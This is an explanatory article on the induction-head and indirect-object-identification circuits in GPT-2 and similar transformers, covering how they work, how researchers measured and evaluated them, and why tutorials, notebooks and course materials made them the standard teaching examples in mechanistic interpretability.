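# Why induction heads and indirect object identification became the standard teaching circuits in interpretability

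## What the two circuits are and how they work

Induction heads and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit are two mechanisms inside transformer language models such as GPT-2. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in an article, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. The IOI circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Both are findings of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs. Newcomers to the field usually learn these two examples first.

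In interpretability research, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic set out induction heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) described them in very small models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022) made a much broader claim about models of every size. Later in 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues) traced indirect object identification (IOI) through GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at the University of California, Berkeley.

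### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A leading space belongs to the token, so " Ralph" in mid-sentence can be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows the tables at the input and output of such a model. The first turns each of 50,257 possible tokens into a list of 768 numbers, and the second turns a list of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token that could come next. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax.

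Between input and output, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's 768 numbers plus some numbers that encode the position. GPT-2 small then applies 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, and each component takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into contributions from single components by treating a nearly linear rescaling step as linear.

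Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight its position receives, and the weights sum to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then uses the weights to mix another set of vectors, called values, from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stressed that a head's parameters therefore have two separable parts, one that sets where information comes from and one that sets what the head copies. An MLP layer transforms the information already held at a single position and moves nothing between positions.

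### Measuring an answer and intervening on the model

The standard measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook from the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, includes an example in which John and Mary go to the store and the prompt breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and " John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, which makes " Mary" about 15 times as probable as " John" (*e* to the power 2.74 is about 15.5, and 70.07 divided by 4.54 is about 15.4).

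The subtraction also removes many effects unrelated to the task. For example, anything that makes names in general more likely than words like "the" or "them" raises both logits, so it cancels out. The notebook uses each of four sentence patterns twice, once with each name as the right answer, because GPT-2 small is slightly biased toward "John" over "Mary". The average logit difference over those eight prompts is 3.55, which makes the right name roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

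Researchers find out which components produce such a number by interfering with the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, setting the values of one first-layer head to zero raises the model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, from 3.999 to 5.453 on a single sentence. Zero is an arbitrary replacement because later components may depend on the head's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used an average instead.

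Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. The main demo uses two versions of the sentence about the bottle of milk that differ in one word. In the first, the second clause starts "Mary gave", so the right answer is "John". In the second, it starts "John gave", so the right answer is "Mary". The logit difference, "John" minus "Mary", is 4.276 on the first prompt and −2.738 on the second, a gap of 7.014. The experimenter runs the model on the "John gave" prompt, overwrites one activation with the value saved from the "Mary gave" prompt, and lets the run continue. If the logit difference rises from −2.738 to 0.769, patching that activation has restored half of the gap.

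Repeating this for the residual stream at every layer and position gives a map of where the relevant information is. In the early layers, only the activations at the second occurrence of the repeated name matter. From about layer 8 onward (GPT-2's layers run from 0 to 11), only those at the final word "to" matter. Components in layers 7 and 8, which are part of the full IOI circuit, carry the information from the repeated name to the final word.

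### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues began with very simple transformers, which had two layers or fewer and no MLP layers. They found that a one-layer model holds a large table of three-token associations, in which a head attends from the current token to an earlier one and raises the odds of a third. These tables are crude because a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". One-layer models copy earlier tokens, but only where general word statistics already make them plausible.

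Two-layer models had something more like an algorithm. In a sequence A B … A, where A is "Michael" and B is "Jordan", the circuit predicts B as follows.

1. At the position of "Jordan", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one place back, to "Michael". It adds to the residual stream at "Jordan" a label that amounts to "preceded by Michael".
2. At the second "Michael", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. It computes its keys from the labels, so the key at "Jordan" encodes "Michael". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Jordan".
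3. The induction head copies the token it attends to. Its output raises the logit of "Jordan" as the next token.

The mechanism depends on a shifted key, in which each position's key encodes the token before it. When the current token had not appeared earlier in the context, the induction heads in these small models attended to a special marker at the start of the text and had no effect.

The circuit needs two layers because of how a head computes its attention weights. The match between two positions depends only on what the residual stream contains at those positions, which in the first layer is just the tokens and their positions. An induction head has to give "Jordan" a large weight because of the token before it, but in the first layer no head has yet copied information about that token to the position of "Jordan". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so one cannot use another's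 output.

Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at each position with the key at the previous position, *k*ⱼ ← *s*·*k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*)·*k*ⱼ₋₁, where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. A single layer can then make the shift without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change gained an ability that ordinary one-layer models lack, using earlier context to improve their predictions, and two-layer models gained it earlier in training than usual.

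Ordinary text is a poor test of the mechanism because "Jordan" often follows "Michael" in training data anyway. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about language couldn't help. Olsson and colleagues then defined an induction head as any head that shows two properties on repeated random tokens. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and copying means raising the logit of the attended token. Their prefix-matching score takes 25 random tokens, repeats them four times, and averages the attention on the predicted positions. TransformerLens uses 50 random tokens repeated twice. The model's loss is high through the first half and drops sharply at the halfway point, and the heads responsible are those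 with high attention exactly 49 places back.

Behaviour of this kind doesn't show how a head works, so Elhage and colleagues examined the weights. In every induction head of their two-layer model, the matrices that perform the matching and the copying had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which is roughly what one would expect of a matrix that maps each token to itself. They considered the eigenvalues good evidence but an imperfect summary. They later found that a software bug had affected one diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads use the output of a further head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is the minimal version of what even a tiny model contains.

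In a replication that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how well the textbook rule describes these heads in a two-layer model. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with perfect one-step-back attention recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the head. Restricting an induction head's attention to exact A B … A matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The textbook rule thus accounts for most of what these heads do, but about a quarter of the induction head's effect remains unexplained.

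Induction heads became famous because Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a passage better than tokens near its start. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens, studied 34 models, and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) and induction heads formed, but neither change occurred in one-layer models.

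Olsson and colleagues report stronger evidence for small models than for large ones. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, which is direct causal evidence. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and rated the evidence there as medium and correlational. Another mechanism that also needs two layers could have formed in the same training window and produced the same curves. In the largest model, they found heads that pass the random-token test and also do more abstract work. One of them attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in its English and French versions. These heads make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role in large models, but they don't establish how broad it is.

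### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues moved from small, purpose-built models to one trained for general use. They described their work as the largest attempt they knew of to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model end to end. They chose IOI partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled with single-token names from a list of 100 and with common single-token places and objects. Half the patterns put the repeated name first and half put it second. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. It scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%.

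Wang et al. worked backwards from the logits using a method they named path patching, which is activation patching restricted to the connection between two chosen components. To test whether head X affects the answer through head Y, the experimenter runs the model on an IOI sentence, holds every other head at its normal output, and swaps in X's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated. The experimenter records the input Y would receive under this swap, then runs the model again with only that input to Y changed and measures how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means the connection matters. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

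The indirect object identification circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 classes. Each head is labeled by its layer and then its number within that layer, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | label that word as preceded by "John" |
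| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | carry the result forward and lower attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
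| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | take over if the name movers are missing |

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit starts by detecting the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads also detect the repetition, using the mechanism already described. A previous-token head has labelled "and", the word after the first "John", as preceded by "John". At the second "John", an induction head matches that label and attends to "and".

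The IOI circuit contains the entire induction circuit, so someone who has learned the induction circuit already knows two of the IOI circuit's seven classes of heads, previous-token heads and induction heads. Wang and colleagues confirmed these labels outside the IOI sentences by running GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 fit the induction label more loosely because their attention is more diffuse, and Wang and colleagues call them fuzzy induction heads.

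In repeated text, an induction head's output predicts the next token, which in this sentence would be "and". In IOI, however, later heads use that output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to the position of the first "John". When the researchers patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs that carried altered positions, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in a different name at the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The researchers did not work out how the pointer operates.

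It is odd that the model uses induction heads to detect repeated tokens, since duplicate token heads do this more simply. The best guess in the TransformerLens notebook is that training had produced induction heads anyway, and the IOI circuit could reuse them because they activate only on repeated tokens.

The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject, the grammatical role of "John") move information from the second "John" to the final "to". On average they give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Their output feeds into the queries of the name mover heads and lowers the attention those heads give to "John". It contains both the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs where one or both were wrong. The logit difference came out close to 2.31·*P* + 0.99·*T*, so position counts for more than twice as much as the name.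 *P* is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. *T* works the same way for the name itself and is 0 when the name is a random one. The formula gives 3.30 when both are correct (measured 3.55) and −3.30 when both are inverted (measured −3.16), in which case the model confidently answers "John".

The remaining heads, the name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through each head's copying weights and read off the logits. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

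The backup name movers were one of two classes that came as a surprise. Each class in the circuit has several heads that do similar work, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, which had contributed little before, now wrote "Mary" into the output. Four of these backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the effect might come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could encourage spare capacity.

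The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit where the name movers raise it. On the prompts in TransformerLens' notebook, head 10.7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads keep the model from being too confident, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Both classes matter for method as well as for IOI, because ablating a component understates what it was doing if another component compensates for the loss.

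The count of 26 heads is partly a convention. The researchers picked the backup heads using an effect-size threshold of 2%, which they called arbitrary, and they reported that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The version Wang and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 listed 28 heads, also in 7 classes.

### How much of the behaviour the IOI circuit covers

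Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which later work widely adopted. All three compare logit differences after knocking out parts of the model. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would not remove the information that a name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats one.

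Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's when everything outside the circuit (here, all the other attention heads) is knocked out. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

That figure alone can mislead. If a model had two identical circuits, either of which was enough to give the right answer, a researcher who found only one would have a perfectly faithful account that missed half the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that, for any set of heads *K* inside the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit and removing *K* from the whole model should leave similar logit differences. Here, removing all the known circuit's heads from the model changes nothing, because the other circuit remains, but removing them from the known circuit leaves nothing to produce the answer. This mismatch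 shows that the account is incomplete.

With 26 heads, there are too many possible sets to check them all. Random sets and sets made up of one whole class produced only small mismatches. A search that added heads to *K* one at a time to maximize the mismatch found sets scoring up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (This percentage matches the faithfulness figure by coincidence.) These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the test shows that the circuit is missing something but doesn't identify the missing part.

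Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed this test, but the smallest contributions were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The researchers also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only two heads each for the induction and duplicate token classes. It was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, with a gap of 0.1, but did worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. Under the adversarial search, the most demanding test, both circuits failed about equally badly.

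The account did correctly predict one kind of error. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part where John hands something over. The model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers conceded that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The examples also fall outside the templates they had used to map the heads. Chris Olah, who led the Anthropic work on induction heads, also noted that the IOI analysis covers only a narrow range of text, in a February 2023 note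 appended to the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

The circuit also consists entirely of attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only attention can move a name from one position to another, and they left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments. In a side experiment, knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP layer had little effect. Knocking out the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that "John" had the higher logit. The 26 heads therefore perform the task only with the MLP layers in place, and Wang and colleagues left the study of what those layers contribute to future research.

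## Why these two tasks were chosen and why they are easy to show

Redwood's researchers picked indirect object identification (IOI) because they expected they could explain it. Anthropic's researchers came across induction heads while reverse-engineering very small language models. Both teams gave research reasons for their work, but some of what makes the two circuits easy to teach has little to do with those reasons.

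### The behaviours Redwood wanted

In 2022, before publishing the IOI paper, Redwood asked the public to suggest more behaviours for it to study. It set three conditions in a post called *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*.

The task had to be common in the model's training text, and ideally a regular expression (a search pattern for text) could find every instance of it. This works for acronyms, because an organisation's name followed by an opening bracket is easy to search for. Redwood conceded that IOI fits this condition less well, because it is harder to find exactly the sentences that involve it.

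A simple heuristic also had to solve the task. For acronyms, the heuristic is to join the first letters of the capitalised words and close the bracket. For IOI, it is to fill in the name that has appeared only once. Redwood preferred heuristics that a Python function could carry out, but would consider tasks where a person had to supply the answers. The heuristic didn't have to work every time. Some real acronyms, for example, don't follow the first-letter rule.

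Finally, GPT-2 small had to perform the task. Redwood described the model as "frankly not that good at most things", so it required only that the expected answer have a high enough probability, even if it wasn't the highest.

Redwood considered induction and acronyms the best fits among the tasks it knew. Its example of induction was the name "Tchaikovsky", which GPT-2 splits into four tokens. Besides these two and IOI, it listed the following candidates:

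- writing a person's email address, given their name and employer
- making a verb agree with its subject when another noun stands between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are"
- continuing a series of citation numbers, from [1] to [2]
- variations on induction and IOI, such as choosing among more than two names, inferring a surname from a relative's name, or guessing an image's file name from its description after one example

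Redwood was less keen on closing brackets, docstrings (programmers' descriptions inside their code), or close variations of known examples. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, was offering a bounty for similar suggestions.

Readers suggested more tasks. One proposed completing "Lisa is great. I really like" with "her", but worried that the algorithm was too simple to be interesting. Another noticed that "either" makes a later "or" likely. A third tested GPT-2 small on converting miles to kilometres, and it mostly got the format right but the numbers wrong.

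These conditions are weaker evidence about IOI than they may seem. Redwood published them after doing the IOI work, so they describe what it wanted in its next tasks. They don't show that it had checked IOI against the same list, and by its own account IOI would not have ranked first.

### Searching under the streetlight

In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues explained that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and can be solved by a simple procedure. Writing about the project for other researchers, they said they had picked IOI in large part because it is a "crisp, algorithmic task" and therefore easier to interpret.

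They argued that an algorithm needs discrete steps, which are more likely to leave discrete components in the model. A task that depends on many loose word associations gives a researcher less to isolate. They also thought that a single circuit was more likely to produce most of an algorithmic behaviour, whereas other behaviours might come from a mixture of circuits. They suspected that most of a language model's behaviour is of the harder kind, with many small heuristics spread across its components.

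A fixed sentence pattern also makes experiments easier. The researchers could generate as many IOI sentences as they liked, with matching three-name sentences as a baseline. Activation patching and ablation both need such a comparison set, and for many behaviours it isn't obvious what the set should contain.

The researchers studied an easy task in a real language model, which is harder to explain completely than a toy model. They thought that lessons from a model with all its other behaviours present were more likely to hold for larger ones. They also hoped for evidence that mechanistic interpretability of large models wasn't doomed to fail.

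The IOI researchers called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They studied behaviours they already knew about and favoured the ones they expected to succeed with. They warned that IOI is therefore probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. It also does not represent the behaviours someone might most want to understand.

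Even this task was less clear-cut than it looked. The logit difference varied across sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, and the researchers had no good hypothesis for why. They thought it likely that each sentence template uses a slightly different circuit, and that they had found the circuit most active across the set.

Wang and colleagues defended such narrow work by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology, where close attention to one species leads to discoveries about others. Similarly, a detailed account of one task can reveal phenomena that are likely to occur elsewhere. This argument is compatible with the streetlight warning. One well-studied case is enough to prove that a model can contain backup heads, but it gives little evidence of how common they are or how hard the next behaviour will be to explain.

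### Nanda's advice on choosing a problem

Soon after the IOI paper came out, Nanda wrote advice for newcomers who wanted to find their own circuits. He considered a problem most tractable if it is roughly algorithmic, the answer is a single token, there are two natural candidates for that answer (one right and one wrong), and the structure comes up often in training text. He gave IOI as a great example of such a problem.

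Two of these points match Redwood's conditions, and the other two are about measurement. If the answer is one token, the researcher has to explain only one prediction at one position, whereas a longer answer involves several predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. If there are two natural candidates, the researcher can subtract one logit from the other and use the difference as the measure in every experiment.

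Redwood thought acronyms were the better fit, but IOI became a standard example and acronyms didn't. This may be partly because an acronym's letters can take several tokens, and there is no obvious wrong answer whose score can be subtracted from the right answer's. Researchers later traced three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small to a circuit of eight heads, and they believed theirs was the first study of its kind to cover several consecutive tokens.

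Nanda also pointed out that IOI is mainly about moving information, which is what attention heads do. He expected tasks that depend on MLP layers to be harder, because researchers understood those layers less well. His example was predicting "sundae" after "ice cream". The model has to combine "ice" with "cream", since neither "ice rink" nor "clotted cream" should lead to "sundae". Combining them probably needs an MLP layer.

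He called it a reasonable objection that IOI is a cherry-picked task on a tiny model. But he said he had learned a lot from IOI anyway, including that models contain redundant heads and reuse induction heads for other purposes. He wrote that research on less cherry-picked problems is "what we actually want", but recommended that beginners start with a tractable problem, learn the skills, and try harder ones later.

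There were few solved examples to choose from. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda described IOI as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. He suggested studying acronyms, email addresses, pronouns, verb conjugation and counting objects next, and elsewhere said he wanted at least 20 published examples. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's later move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

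### How induction heads turned up

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first chose a type of model and then looked for whatever it contained. They wanted the simplest possible transformers, and they left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can affect the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of heads was connected in each of these ways. For keys, let *W* be the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes, and let *M* be the matrix with which the later head compares queries and keys. The score is

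‖*MW*‖ / (‖*M*‖ ‖*W*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys pick up. The researchers then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

In the model the researchers analysed, most heads had no substantial connection of any kind. In the figures they first published, the exception was one first-layer head, which fed into the keys of several second-layer heads. This left them the fairly small problem of working out what those second-layer heads were doing. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for instance within the fragments of "Dursley" and "Potters". This suggested the rule that the researchers then tested with random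 tokens.

Chris Olah, who led the work, described a different starting point in *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, a Stanford CS25 talk from before either paper was out. He began with a puzzle about training, the sudden jump in in-context learning. Two-layer attention-only models showed the jump and one-layer models didn't, so comparing them might reveal its cause. Olah may have started with the puzzle because it makes a good opening for a talk, not because the research began there. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda treated the circuits in the first paper as secondary to its mathematical framework for taking transformers apart.

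None of these accounts describes anyone choosing "continue repeated text" from a list of candidate tasks. The choice of model still limited which circuits could be found, since a model with no MLP layers can only contain circuits made of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

The second paper then looked for the same heads in larger models. Nanda told AXRP that the team found them in every model it examined except the one-layer models. To search so widely, Olsson and colleagues needed a clearer definition. They admitted that the first paper had been vague about what counted as an induction head, and that analysing weights was much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. They therefore chose a definition based on repeated random tokens, which also gave teachers a very simple test.

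### What makes a circuit easy to teach

A problem is easier to teach if someone has already solved it. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how a lead writer of exercises for ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp with free online materials) turns research into coursework. The writer prefers to start from an existing notebook with visible output. A good exercise set teaches both theory and coding, belongs to an active area of research and doesn't need much computing power. Each section should end with a satisfying result, ideally a plot. A task doesn't have to be typical of what language models do to meet these criteria.

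Induction heads are easy to see. Researchers draw a head's attention as a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it can attend to. If a block of random tokens appears twice, an induction head attends a fixed number of places back, so its attention forms a bright diagonal stripe. A student can spot the stripe without knowing how the head works. In FlexModel's *Induction Heads Demo*, a few lines of code score each head by its average attention along this stripe.

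The IOI circuit has no single picture like this. A student can see a name mover head attending to "Mary", but the attention grid doesn't show which earlier heads caused it to attend there. Finding those heads requires intervening on the model, and the useful plots show how much each intervention changed the logit difference. A teacher has to explain patching before students can understand these plots.

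The test for induction heads also needs no dataset, only a random number generator, but it isn't foolproof. According to a demonstration for Penzai, a library for inspecting neural networks, Google's Gemma model tends to do poorly on tokens drawn uniformly at random because it was trained on natural text.

IOI needs only a few suitable sentences, and TransformerLens' notebook uses eight. Nanda, who wrote the notebook, chose names that are one token each and made every prompt 15 tokens long, counting a start marker. If the prompts differed in length, the final word would fall at different positions, and the notebook's simple code for reading off the answer would break. He calls tokens a "massive headache" and advises learners to avoid thinking about them wherever possible in early exploration.

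Both circuits can be studied on free hardware. Nanda estimated that a free Google Colab notebook could roughly handle the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small. But induction heads also exist in much smaller models, where they are easier to follow.

*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a beginner's tutorial, shows that induction is easier to trace in a two-layer model than in GPT-2 small. It uses the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which should continue with "Hart". The learner patches in activations from a version where the surname is "Carroll" and watches where the prediction changes. In GPT-2 small, the surname reaches the final position mostly around layer 10, but the process is spread over several layers. In the two-layer model, each of the induction circuit's two steps takes place in its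 own layer, and the tutorial finds the previous-token head and the induction head responsible. Some details of the smaller model remain unexplained, including a second-layer head that affects the result but whose attention pattern the tutorial could not identify.

An induction head is simple enough for a student to build. In one exercise in Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which Anthropic published the two induction papers, the reader writes the matrices for an induction head by hand, using a version of the algorithm that works with token positions. There is no comparable exercise for the whole IOI circuit, because its discoverers didn't explain it at the level of individual parameters.

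IOI offers practice at investigating a real model with a known answer to check against. In the notebook, readers think about how a transformer could do the task before they run any experiments. For example, counting names would be hard for a head at the final "to", because 0.3 of its attention on each of two "John"s looks the same as 0.6 on one. The repetition is easier to detect at the second "John".

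Nanda then considers two ways the model might avoid answering "John". It could gather all the names and delete the repeated one, which he would expect an MLP layer to do, or it could stop a later head from attending to the repeated name. Different components would write the answer in each case, so the reader can test which is right. Nanda admits that he is "cheating somewhat", since he already knows it's the second, and that he is skimping on rigour to get through the process quickly. Knowing the answer helps a beginner, because a result that disagrees with it probably means a mistake in the code, whereas in new research an unexpected result might be a discovery.

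A lesson on either circuit can also end with a plot. For induction heads, the plot can show the stripe in the attention pattern or the sudden drop in loss when the random tokens begin to repeat. The IOI exercises in ARENA work through several kinds of path patching and build up to a bar chart from the original paper that shows how much each head in the circuit contributes.

About 14 months after the IOI paper appeared, Nanda reviewed it and called it one of his favourite interpretability papers of 2022. He said it was really useful to have a concrete circuit to reason with, and that he often used IOI as his standard example when teaching or thinking something through. He also valued the paper because one example is enough to prove that oddities such as backup heads exist. But he didn't find the paper easy to read, and he tended to send people to other resources to learn its techniques.

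## How notebooks, guides and lists of open problems spread them

By the end of 2022, a beginner could learn both circuits from free exercises, notebooks and videos. Anthropic wrote the first exercises, and Redwood released the code for its IOI paper. Neel Nanda made much of the rest, and his choice of examples had little competition. In his first starter guide, he apologised for linking mostly to his own resources and explained that few other people were making any.

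### From exercises to software

In Anthropic's 2021 Transformer Circuits Thread exercises, the reader builds an induction head in two ways and can check the answers against worked solutions. The first way, called pointer arithmetic, doesn't use a previous-token head.

1. At the second A, a head in the first layer attends to the earlier A and copies that token's position.
2. At the same place, a head in the second layer moves the copied position forward by one, attends to the token there, which is B, and copies it.

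Moving a position forward is a rotation. The model in the exercise stores position *n* as pairs of numbers, cos(α*n*) and sin(α*n*), for several values of α. A fixed matrix turns each pair into the pair for the next position:

cos(α(*n* + 1)) = cos α · cos(α*n*) − sin α · sin(α*n*)

sin(α(*n* + 1)) = sin α · cos(α*n*) + cos α · sin(α*n*)

The same weights therefore work at every position. The first head must also avoid attending to the current token, because the token most similar to the second A is the second A itself. It can do this by scoring each candidate on how well its content matches, minus a constant times how well its position matches.

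In the last exercise, the reader builds the version with a previous-token head. Some models need this version because they use rotary attention, in which position affects where a head attends but is not information the head can copy.

Nanda's open-source library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens, let beginners look for such heads in trained models. It loads GPT-2 and similar models and lets the user read or overwrite their activations. Nanda wanted researchers to see the results of an idea quickly enough that research would feel like play, and he told AXRP that fun was a significant part of why he did interpretability himself. The library's main demo introduces new users to both circuits by demonstrating activation patching on an IOI sentence and finding induction heads with repeated random tokens. A second notebook, the Exploratory Analysis Demo, uses IOI throughout.

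Redwood's code for the IOI paper came with a notebook of the main experiments. In November 2022, Nanda posted a two-part video discussing the paper with three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. The first part covers the main ideas, and in the second they read through the technical details. He made similar videos about both induction-head papers.

Alongside the IOI video, Nanda linked to his library, Redwood's code and his own notebook, which he offered as a model for how to begin exploring any task. He also listed ideas for further work, eight from Variengien and two from Conmy, nearly all about the IOI circuit. Most of the ten reappeared the following month in a much longer list of open problems.

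### How the method travelled with the example

Nanda intended people to copy the code in the Exploratory Analysis Demo, a TransformerLens notebook. In it, he describes the code as simple, generic and easy to paste into projects on other tasks and models.

The user supplies a list of sentence patterns, each with a gap for the repeated name, and a list of name pairs. A loop turns them into prompts, and a short function computes the average logit difference. Later plots use this average to show how much each layer or head contributes and how much of the behaviour patching restores. A beginner can study another task by replacing only the two lists, and can switch models by changing the model's name in one line.

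The longer list gave beginners a reason to do this. In December 2022, Nanda, in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published a series of posts that sorted problems into nine categories. The post on finding circuits "in the wild", meaning in models that nobody designed to be easy to interpret, recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Pick a behaviour of the model, such as IOI.
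2. Try many variations of the input, including some meant to confuse the model.
3. Think of ways a transformer could do the task, and of experiments that could prove each one wrong.
4. Copy the exploratory notebook and run it on a few good prompts to see which parts of the model matter.
5. Look for a duller explanation, or a flaw in the technique.
6. Move on to more prompts and stricter methods, such as path patching.

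Anyone who copies the notebook also inherits choices that suited IOI. The code works only for a one-token answer with a single wrong alternative, so users must write a new measure for any other kind of task before the plots are meaningful. Some of these limits are not hard to remove. For example, the notebook includes instructions for handling prompts of different lengths by padding them on the left. But a beginner gets results sooner with a task structured like IOI.

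Nanda also suggested the same notebook as a starting point for a different category, very small language models. He told readers to change the model's name rather than start from scratch. One reader replied that they had loaded a one-layer model and felt lost. The IOI tutorial had a specific measure of success, and they had no comparable task for the new model.

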